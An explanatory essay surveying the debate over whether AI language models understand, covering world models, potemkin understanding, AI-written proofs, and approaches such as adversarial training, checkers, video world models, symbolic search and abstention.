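Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in 2023 that a network trained to predict text accurately is "learning a world model" that includes people's hopes and motivations. The Yale Review groups Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, with Sutskever.

The argument is that text is mostly about the world, so a wrong picture of the world leads to wrong predictions. Suppose a woman in a story leaves an ice cube in a hot pan for an hour. Knowing that ice melts and water boils away helps to predict what she finds. A model could memorise many stories about ice, but new stories combine familiar things in new ways, and a model that represents what is happening can predict far more of them.

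Bender and Koller argue that because people constantly have new things to say, an octopus without access to meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, and would eventually fail. Sutskever uses nearly the same fact to argue the opposite, that training pushes a network towards something better than memorising because it cannot memorise everything.

But training rewards anything that predicts well enough. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a program reads an argument that people convicted of felonies should be allowed to vote, because someone who stole a car at 17 shouldn't be barred for life. The program must then choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT, a Google language model, did nearly as well as people. But words such as "not" helped predict the right answer, and when researchers removed that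 clue, BERT did no better than guessing. The networks trained on orbits and taxi routes also predicted very well despite having poor models of gravity and Manhattan.

So good prediction can produce a world model, as in Othello, but doesn't guarantee one. Sutskever said in 2025 that these models "somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people". That is compatible with his 2023 claim if the models represent the world well where the training text is dense and poorly elsewhere, but his 2023 claim was stronger than that.

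### An unfamiliar kind of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer argue that human understanding depends on concepts, which they describe as mental models that include causes and effects. These let people generalise from little data, imagine what would have happened otherwise and explain their conclusions. The language models of 2022 mostly lacked these abilities. But Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether enormous systems of correlations could amount to "a new, nonhuman form of understanding", and ask whether it would still make sense to call the correlations spurious if they gave a system abilities that people lack.

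Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, make a similar case about intelligence, which they define as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in different environments. They deny that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale, because there are many possible goals and environments and no neutral way to weight them. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", and expect even a very capable strange intelligence to fail at some things people find obvious. Mistaking a strawberry for a toy poodle is a blind spot in an image classifier, much as optical illusions are in people.

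*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests that such a system might work like a jury in relays, with each panel leaving notes for the next. The final verdict may be right even though no single panel understood the whole case. Language models also pass information through many layers, with several mechanisms working in parallel, as when Claude added 36 and 59 by two separate paths.

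A critic could object that the word "strange" lets any success count as understanding and any failure as strangeness. Those who hold this position therefore need to specify what a system understands and in what respects. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) is more specific, crediting current models with functional understanding in limited domains but not with the lasting learning or stable internal state that humanlike understanding would need. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell suggests that deep understanding may be understanding along many dimensions at once. A chatbot can, for instance, write a coherent short story and then make strange mistakes when someone asks questions about it. Researchers can test this suggestion by checking which abilities go together.

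### A library or a mind

The psychologist Alison Gopnik, the political scientist Henry Farrell and several colleagues regard large AI models as cultural technologies, like writing, printing or libraries, and think the debate starts from the wrong comparison. The Yale Review adds markets and bureaucracies, because they too let people use information that many others have gathered. On their view, asking whether a model understands is like asking whether a library understands its books. Farrell also draws on literary theory, in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, for an account of writing that does not assume an author.

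This view explains some of the evidence well. If a model is a way of drawing on what people have written, it should do best on tasks and answers that are common in text, as McCoy and colleagues found. The view also explains why a model sounds like a person without assuming that it is like one. Whether we compare a model to a person or a library has practical effects too. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has defended training on copyrighted books by comparing it to a person reading textbooks and creating new knowledge. Mitchell points out that this defence wouldn't work if we regarded the model as a library.

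One objection is that libraries don't work out the rules of hidden games. Gopnik and Farrell could answer that markets have no minds, yet they also produce new information, such as a price that no single trader knew. That is a fair answer to the claim that only a mind can produce something new, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model. A system could be a cultural technology and still contain a world model, so calling it a technology doesn't settle whether it understands anything.

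*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) takes a related approach, treating whether a model understands as less important than where meaning arises between a person and the model. The octopus's victim, for example, found its vague praise meaningful because she assumed a person had written it.

### From strange errors to no understanding

In 2018 Mitchell treated strange errors as evidence that understanding is missing. Psychologists would first want to separate competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons between people and machines. Mitchell explains in Quanta Magazine that one student may know how to solve a problem but freeze in the exam, while another may have memorised the solution and be lost if the problem changes slightly.

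Some AI errors are failures of performance rather than competence. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on hidden games partly because the test software deleted its reasoning after every move, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually got the car-wash question right once it had to state the goal first. Models can also score well without the competence a test is meant to measure. Several answered questions about X-rays that nobody had shown them, much as Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s, seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. A psychologist found that Hans was reading people's faces, and failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer.

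People also make systematic errors about things they understand. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and that the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Nobody concludes that people who get this wrong don't understand addition, because they can usually see the mistake when someone points it out.

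A single strange error is weak evidence that a system doesn't understand. The evidence is stronger if the error persists after testers remove obstacles to good performance, and if it appears in many versions of the same problem. KataGo's trouble with rings nearly meets both conditions, since it persisted through more search, more training and new kinds of ring. Even this is evidence of only one missing or faulty concept. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that one bizarre failure can't show that a system lacks intelligence in general.

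### Models that define a concept and misapply it

A pattern of answers can be more revealing than a single error. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, looked for one that they think no person would produce. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f that sorts possible examples into valid and invalid, and call the correct one f\*. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. An exam can therefore use a small set of questions, which they call a keystone, that only someone with the correct interpretation would answer correctly. In symbols, if S is the keystone and f is a human interpretation,

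f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S implies f = f\*

A language model might misunderstand a concept in ways people don't, so it could pass an exam on the concept without understanding it. Researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages said to have impressed a Russian empress.

The main test used definitions as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. They got 94.2% of the definitions right. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly.

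| Task | Reported potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the error rate in the first row so that guessing would score 1. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. But the post halves all three rates when only the first had been doubled, so it understates the errors on the other two tasks.

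Its main and stronger criticism is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, like the jargon-repeating students Browning and LeCun describe, so a correct definition doesn't reliably show that a person understands a concept either. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of failures that someone who understood the concept would not make, but they did not give the tasks to people. Without human results, nobody can say how unusual a 28 or 40% error rate is. The critic suspects that people would do better, and still regards the models' results as some evidence that they generalise badly.

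The researchers also tried larger keystones, with correct classifications added to the definition, but these improved the results only modestly. However, the researchers counted a concept as understood only if the model then answered ten more questions correctly. A model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would meet this strict standard for only 60% of concepts.

Another test measured how consistent the models were. Each model produced an example or deliberate non-example of a concept, and later judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, but OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, did so less than 2% of the time, so incoherence isn't common to all language models. Consistency doesn't guarantee correctness, though. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only about 2% of cases but made more errors in editing than the older DeepSeek-V3.

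In an example from Mancoridis and colleagues, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to write a rhyme that fitted it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. They interpret this as a sign that the model only appears to have the concept. But two of the three answers were right, so the model could equally have the concept and have failed to apply it. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, though the PotARCin tests found a similar gap in newer ones. These often produced the right grid but failed to use the same rule in other ways, although much of that gap looked like ordinary inconsistency.

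### From proofs to understanding

The opposite inference is that an achievement shows understanding. At the end of 2026, AI systems settled the Riemann hypothesis and two other famous problems. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, settling a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns two similar quantities, the determinant and the permanent. For a square of four numbers, with a and b above c and d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For large squares, a computer can find the determinant quickly, but the proofs show that no method can find the permanent with polynomially many additions and multiplications.

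On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a ball rotates, its axis stays in place. The problem asks whether every operation in a broad class on an infinite-dimensional space likewise keeps some smaller part of the space within itself. Claude constructed one that doesn't. Proof-checking programs have accepted this proof, as well as the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the Riemann hypothesis.

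The models can't have merely retrieved known answers to get these results, because there were none. They may have combined known methods, but mathematicians do that too. Discussing an earlier AI solution that joined two areas of mathematics, Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that she considers such combinations creative. She also wanted to know how many wrong paths the model had tried first. She recalled that a program called EURISKO used to generate hundreds of mathematical ideas, most of them junk, and people had to pick out the good ones.

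Wrong paths matter because finding a proof takes only one success in many tries (pass@k, not pass^k), so the proofs show little about how reliable a single attempt is. But blind search couldn't have found them, because an argument with 500 steps and ten options at each step could go 10⁵⁰⁰ ways. The models must have been very good at guessing what to try next, which is strong evidence of mathematical ability. On accounts that define understanding by what a system can do, it is also evidence of understanding.

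Sceptics reply that mathematics is a special case. Kruer made this argument in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, written before the November proofs about an earlier result on the equations of fluid flow. A theorem states exactly what the model must prove, and a proof checker can test the result, whereas most work has neither an exact specification nor a comparable test. Kruer notes that even in chip design, where engineers write exact specifications, a typical project has about three people working on specification and checking for each designer.

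Kruer's point limits what the proofs show about other work more than what they show about mathematics. A checker can reject a bad proof but can't supply the idea for a good one. Still, training against a checker may produce great skill where checking is easy and much less where it isn't, and we can't tell from the proofs how far the skill extends. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that machines can never match people's general intelligence because it depends on complex systems that mathematics can describe only in part. A proof about exactly defined objects doesn't contradict that claim.

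Mitchell compares the proofs that AI might produce with Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory over Garry Kasparov, which didn't lead to success in other fields. The comparison is only partly fair, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software and win hidden games. But the best models still miscount objects in pictures, so a model that can prove a great theorem may lack abilities that a person who could prove it would normally have.

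The proofs also bear on the octopus thought experiment. No one can see or touch an operation on an infinite-dimensional space, so lacking senses matters far less here than it does for learning about coconuts. A proof checker's verdicts also provide information beyond text, much like the code tests that Bender and Koller accept. The proofs are therefore evidence against the idea that a system needs a body to do advanced mathematics, but hardly any evidence against the idea that text alone can't teach it what a coconut is.

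### What would count against each position

Bender and Koller suggest a good test of their own claim, in which a system is trained on English text and many photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and then asked how many dogs in a picture are jumping. They consider this impossible, so correct answers on many new pictures would be strong evidence against their claim. They also concede that accurate translation learned without any matched sentences would seem to contradict their conclusion, but add that it might instead show that translation doesn't require understanding. If they gave that reply to every success, no behaviour could count as evidence against their claim. Mitchell's emphasis on bodies and active learning is easier to test, because it would lose much of its support if models without bodies stopped making errors that people don't make.

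Sutskever's view would be weakened most if a model kept getting better at predicting text without improving on unfamiliar combinations. Researchers could also change a model's supposed representation of a situation. If this had no effect on its predictions, prediction would not be working the way he describes. The network that predicted orbits without learning a usable law of gravity already counts against the strongest version of his view, that accurate prediction guarantees a network finds the deeper explanation.

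People who think models have an unfamiliar kind of understanding should expect a model's abilities to have some stable pattern, even an odd one. If success with a concept in one task did not predict success with it in another, there would be little reason to speak of any kind of understanding. GPT-6.2 Astra fits their view so far, since it fails nearly the same easy questions every time. It would also count against their view if models came to make the same errors as people on the same items, because the models' intelligence would no longer look strange.

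The comparison with a library would be hard to defend if a system gathered knowledge that people had never recorded, kept it, and used it for purposes of its own. Astra has already gathered such knowledge in hidden games, though its weights did not change as it played. Gopnik and Farrell can still say that people chose the games and set the goal. They would find it harder to account for a system that kept learning after the task was over, about something nobody had asked it to study.

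## Attempts to remove these failures

Developers can make AI failures rarer without settling whether their systems understand anything. Error rates on new cases can show that failures have become rarer, but to find out whether a system has also learned the idea behind a repair, researchers have to test it on related cases that the repair did not cover. Researchers have tried five main approaches to removing failures, and most of the published results are error rates.

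### Training on collected failures

The most direct approach is to collect cases that a system gets wrong and train on them, as KataGo's developers did with ring attacks. Raising a kind of case from one training example in 10,000 to one in 100 gives it about a hundred times as much influence on the weights.

Developers can also change what training minimises. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues sorted training examples into groups, such as waterbirds photographed against water and waterbirds photographed against land. Instead of the average error over all examples, they lowered this quantity:

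the largest, over all groups *g*, of (average error on group *g*)

One attempt concentrated training on whichever group of examples the network was doing worst on. Combined with measures to stop the network from fitting its training data too closely, this raised accuracy on the worst group by 10 to 40 percentage points on three tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. But somebody has to identify the groups first, and nobody had done that for X-rays of untreated collapsed lungs.

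Unknown gaps take longer to fix because developers have to find them first. Suppose there are 1,000 unusual kinds of situation, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being the next case. The chance of not having seen a particular kind after *n* cases is (1 − 1/1,000,000)ⁿ, which is about 37% after a million cases. By then, a developer would have missed about 368 of the 1,000 kinds and seen about another 368 exactly once.

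The kinds seen once give an estimate of what is missing, by a formula that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out:

chance that the next case is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / cases seen

In this case, the formula gives 368 in a million, which matches the true figure. The formula is useful only if people can agree on when two situations are of the same kind, which is hard to do for situations on a street.

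Training on known failures clearly makes them rarer, but results up to late 2026 suggest that it often doesn't teach the general idea. Each new KataGo network soon beat the attack it had trained on, but often lost to one that used a ring of a different shape. Newer chatbots usually solve the car-wash puzzle, perhaps because it entered their training data, but the best of 12 models avoided similar traps only about 55% of the time.

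### Longer reasoning and outside checks

A second approach uses more computation on each answer without changing the network. The model reasons for longer or makes several attempts, and an external check rejects bad answers. This can help with rare cases because answers to unusual problems may be no harder to check than answers to common ones.

How much it helps depends on the checker. Suppose a model is right with probability *p* on each attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer but also a fraction *f* of the wrong ones. Then

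share of accepted answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

If a checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right 20% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are right. If the model is right only 1% of the time, the figure falls to 17%. A weak checker is therefore least reliable on the hardest problems, where people need it most. A proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs, so nearly every proof it accepts is correct, however many attempts failed first.

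Running a program is a good but less strict check. Frieder describes a system for the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in which several agents separately write programs to transform the grids and test them. Another stage then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, running an open model on four graphics chips for twelve hours. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, so the score doesn't show how much the testing contributed. A program can also reproduce every demonstration using an unintended rule, as happened with Claude's rule about the second smallest number.

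Majority votes need no checker, but they don't help with questions that a model gets wrong every time.

Answers about images are harder to check than proofs, because a closer look gives a model more information but doesn't reject a wrong reading the way a proof checker rejects a wrong step. Longer reasoning helped little on the visual questions in Humanity's First Exam, and tools for inspecting images have had mixed results. *VIALS-AA* (2026), from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports results on 161 tasks with scientific images. Each model tried every task three times and could run code and examine the images closely. The best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was right all three times on 103 tasks, or 64%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

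When a model paired with a checker succeeds, that is mainly evidence about the combined system. Wrong answers reach users less often, but this is little evidence of whether the model understands the answers that pass the check.

### World models learned from video

Some researchers think the network itself needs a better model of the physical world, learned from video and action. Video shows how a cup tips over, which text seldom describes. A system that can predict the results of its actions could also plan a response to an unfamiliar situation instead of relying on a similar one from its training.

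Yann LeCun, who argued in 2022 that language conveys too little about the world, is the best-known advocate of this approach. He left Meta in late 2025 after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he considers large language models a dead end. His new company, AMI Labs, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

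His group at Meta developed V-JEPA, a video version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns what a camera sees into a list of numbers, *z*. Another network predicts the list for a hidden or later part of the video. When the system also learns about actions, training lowers

error = ‖predictor(*z* now, action) − *z* next‖²

where the double bars stand for the distance between the predicted and the actual list. The system doesn't have to predict every pixel, so it can ignore details such as the movement of individual leaves. But it could reach zero error by giving every scene the same list, so designers have to prevent this, for example by forcing the lists to spread out.

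In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran, Bardes and colleagues trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of video from robots. To plan, a program samples many sequences of actions, uses the model to predict where each would lead, and carries out the one that ends closest to the goal. With this method, robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied no training data could pick up objects and put them down elsewhere.

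*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) compares earlier JEPAs with a newer system that learns to predict and to choose actions at the same time. In planning from images, the newer system raised the success rate from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of physical contact and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks, and it planned 32 times faster. It still failed more than half of the long tasks, probably in part because small errors add up. If a long task had ten equally hard steps, a 46.2% success rate would mean succeeding at each step about 92.6% of the time.

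Robots must also handle distribution shift, such as different lighting or an object that weighs less than expected. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, developed with LeCun, that addresses this directly by responding to such differences while it plans. Earlier in the year, preprints from LeCun's own circle found that current world models were still brittle, according to Tech Times. Outsiders can't easily tell how much progress the companies have made since then, because AMI Labs and its competitors disclose little, according to a TechCrunch report summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

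Google DeepMind's Genie models generate the scene itself. In October 2026, *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced a version that simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound and more advanced physics. gen-ai.news' *Google Deepmind's Genie 4 puts a modern spin on agent designs* (2026) reports that Gemini models work in the background to keep the world consistent, but that longer sessions still contain visible faults. Developers could use such a simulator to stage rare events, such as a pedestrian thrown in front of a car, thousands of times without hurting anyone. Simulated practice would help only as far as the physics was right, and errors are likely to be most common for events that are rare in the training videos.

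These systems bear on understanding more directly than a checker does, because they are meant to represent how the world works. Balestriero reports that LeWAM's internal representations contain information relevant to control. But good predictions aren't enough, since the network that predicted orbits had no usable law of gravity. TechRadar's *Google's new Genie 4 'world model' looks incredible* similarly objects to Google's description of Genie 4 as a "key stepping stone" to AGI, because a convincing artificial world doesn't show an understanding of the real one. Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, reports a stronger claim from LeCun and Randall Balestriero, that a small model with the right data can represent the world better than a language model 660 times its size. If so, size isn't what matters most for a good representation, though the small model could still make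 as many strange errors in use.

### Programs and symbols alongside networks

A rule written as a program applies to every input that fits its conditions, however rare. An instruction to mirror a grid works for any size and colours, whereas Othello-GPT learned some of its rules separately for particular squares. Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbols, mainly to gain the generality of written rules.

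A 2026 system called AlexNot shows what symbols can do without any neural network. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe how it solves ARC puzzles by looking for the program that best compresses the demonstrations. In its simplest form, the idea is to find the program with the lowest

total length = length of the program + length of a list correcting its mistakes

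Suppose three demonstrations each end in a 10-by-10 grid whose cells can each be one of ten colours. Listing all 300 cells takes about 997 bits. The instruction "mirror the input" might take 20 bits, which is the total if it gets every cell right. If it gets five cells wrong, giving the position and correct colour of each adds about 12 bits, for a total of about 78. A program that stores the three answers needs about 1,000 bits and is useless on a new grid. Choosing the smallest total therefore favours rules that may also work on new grids.

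Finding that program is the hard part, because 100 basic operations can form 100⁵, or ten billion, five-step programs. AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies promising programs and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern detectors, based on ideas such as movement and counting, guide the search towards likely operations.

AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time and costing $0.000035 per puzzle. In the 2025 competition, the winner, NVARC, scored 24.0% and the third-place entry scored 12.6%, according to ARC Prize. Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC and scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. NVARC's score and the combined score come from different sets of puzzles, so adding AlexNot may have gained more or less than the 7.5-point difference between them. Faisal reports that the winning score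 in December 2026 was 91.25%, far above the combined system's.

Case and Danger don't want the field to return to purely symbolic AI, and the best systems already combine symbolic methods with neural networks. Frieder's agents are language models that write programs, and GPT-6 Astra kept symbolic notes on the games it played. The unsolved problem is how to represent the world accurately in symbols, since even a perfect program can't make up for a network that misreads a picture.

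A program's great advantage for judging understanding is that people can read it, so researchers don't need a probe to see whether AlexNot found the intended rule. Case and Danger also report that another version of the system recovered known equations in physics, the life sciences and business from sparse, noisy measurements. That is better evidence of a usable model than accurate prediction alone, though searching among formulas makes laws easier to find. Those who accept that understanding is compression can say that AlexNot understands the puzzles it solves. Bender and Koller would probably disagree, since nothing connects its symbols to anything outside the grids.

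### Declining to answer

A system can also avoid errors by recognising a case it can't handle and leaving it to a person. Whether it should answer depends on how costly a mistake is. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *w* points and declining earns nothing, answering pays when the chance *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > *w* / (1 + *w*)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 9, and no answer earns 0, a system should answer only when its answer is at least 90% likely to be right. Ordinary benchmarks don't penalize wrong answers, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score. Developers who train or select models by such scores encourage guessing.

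Artificial Analysis (2026) uses a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience to test what models know and how often they guess. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

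These rates don't give the share of all answers that are wrong, which is

wrong answers = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 10%. One that answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest gives wrong answers to 6.6%, but it leaves more than half of the questions unanswered. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero but be useless. In its overall index, Artificial Analysis therefore gives accuracy twice as much weight as not guessing. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best combined score on AA-Omniscience in October, although it guessed on 50% of the questions it did not answer correctly.

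The low rates for the Gemini models show that a leading model can decline to answer most of the factual questions it would get wrong. But in other domains, systems make many of their strange errors with high confidence. KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% shortly before it lost a ring of stones, and the sliding-tile network gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%. Having a system decline only when its confidence is low would not prevent either error.

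Inconsistency may be a better warning sign in such cases. One test in Artificial Analysis's Decision Index checks whether a model's decision stays the same when its options are reordered or reworded, and whether it changes correctly when the question is negated. A developer could send cases that fail such a check to a person, but that person has to be available and right. A service with a million cases a day that hands over 2% of them needs people to handle 20,000 a day. Waymo's remote workers fell behind during the San Francisco power cut, and one of them told a car that a school bus wasn't there.

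Declining to answer reduces wrong answers without adding right ones, so it doesn't extend what a system understands. But a person who understands a subject can usually tell roughly where their understanding ends. If a model could do this reliably in unfamiliar domains, it would have at least one ability that people associate with understanding.

### The cognitive dark matter proposal

Recognising one's own limits is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, argue that AI systems lack this and several other abilities because their training data contain little evidence of them. A finished essay, for example, doesn't record the plans its author dropped or when the author noticed a mistake. The paper uses the term "cognitive dark matter" for mental functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour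 alone, including cognitive flexibility, lifelong learning, common sense and finding new explanations.

In one test, three leading models of late 2025 had to write a web page for practising chess positions in which one move gives checkmate. The models wrote good code for the board but often supplied impossible positions. Even after repeated feedback from the researchers, Claude Code kept using the same failing method, although its program already included a chess library that could have checked the positions.

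Their other evidence comes from long tasks. If a system has the same chance of failing in every minute, its success rate falls exponentially with the length of the task. They fit a more general curve, which can be written as

success rate = 0.5^((t / t₅₀)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes people, and t₅₀ is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time. When *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on, as it might if the worker notices and corrects mistakes. The last column below is calculated from the curve.

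| | *k* | Success on tasks ten times as long as t₅₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant chance of failing | 1 | 0.1% |
| Models since GPT-4 | 0.68 | 4% |
| People | 0.36 | 20% |

Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, t₅₀ rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but *k* hardly changed. Mineault and colleagues conclude that models have become less likely to fail at each step without getting better at recovering from failures. This is consistent with failures becoming rarer without a deeper change in the models. However, some of the gap between the human and model values of *k* may reflect variation between people. A group of people with different skills would produce a low *k* even if each person had a constant chance of failing, because the weaker ones drop out early and the stronger ones carry on.

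Mineault and colleagues propose adding three kinds of data to training. Researchers could fit psychological models to large records of behaviour and train AI on the hidden variables those models infer. They could record how people solve problems, by tracking their eye movements or asking them to think aloud. They could also record brain activity during the task. Mineault and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training on brain recordings improved audio and video models and made networks more resistant to adversarial inputs. But most of the large brain datasets cover vision and language, which AI already handles well.

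Mineault and colleagues cite the ARC tests in the August 2026 version of their proposal as evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar rules. A month later, GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's harness, which weakens that example. OpenAI has published little about how it trained Astra, but if ordinary data and methods were enough, the ability was easier to learn from behaviour than the proposal implies. They accept that conventional research may solve the problem before neuroscience can help.

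One proposal is to train models on recordings of people's thinking as well as their behaviour. Its proponents suggest collecting about 500 hours of well-labelled data before anyone pays for more, perhaps from games such as chess or Diplomacy, where researchers can compare the value of the two kinds of recording. A fair test would train copies of one model with the same amount of computation. One copy would get only people's moves, another would also get their eye movements or spoken thoughts, and a third would get the same recordings matched to the wrong games. The proposal would gain strong support if only the correctly matched recordings helped, and if they helped on tasks unlike the games.

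Mineault and colleagues also want the remaining failures to be ones that people can anticipate and correct, so comparing error rates would not be enough. Researchers could measure part of this by checking whether the model with the recordings fails on the same items as people more often than the other two copies do. The model could pass that test without making fewer errors.
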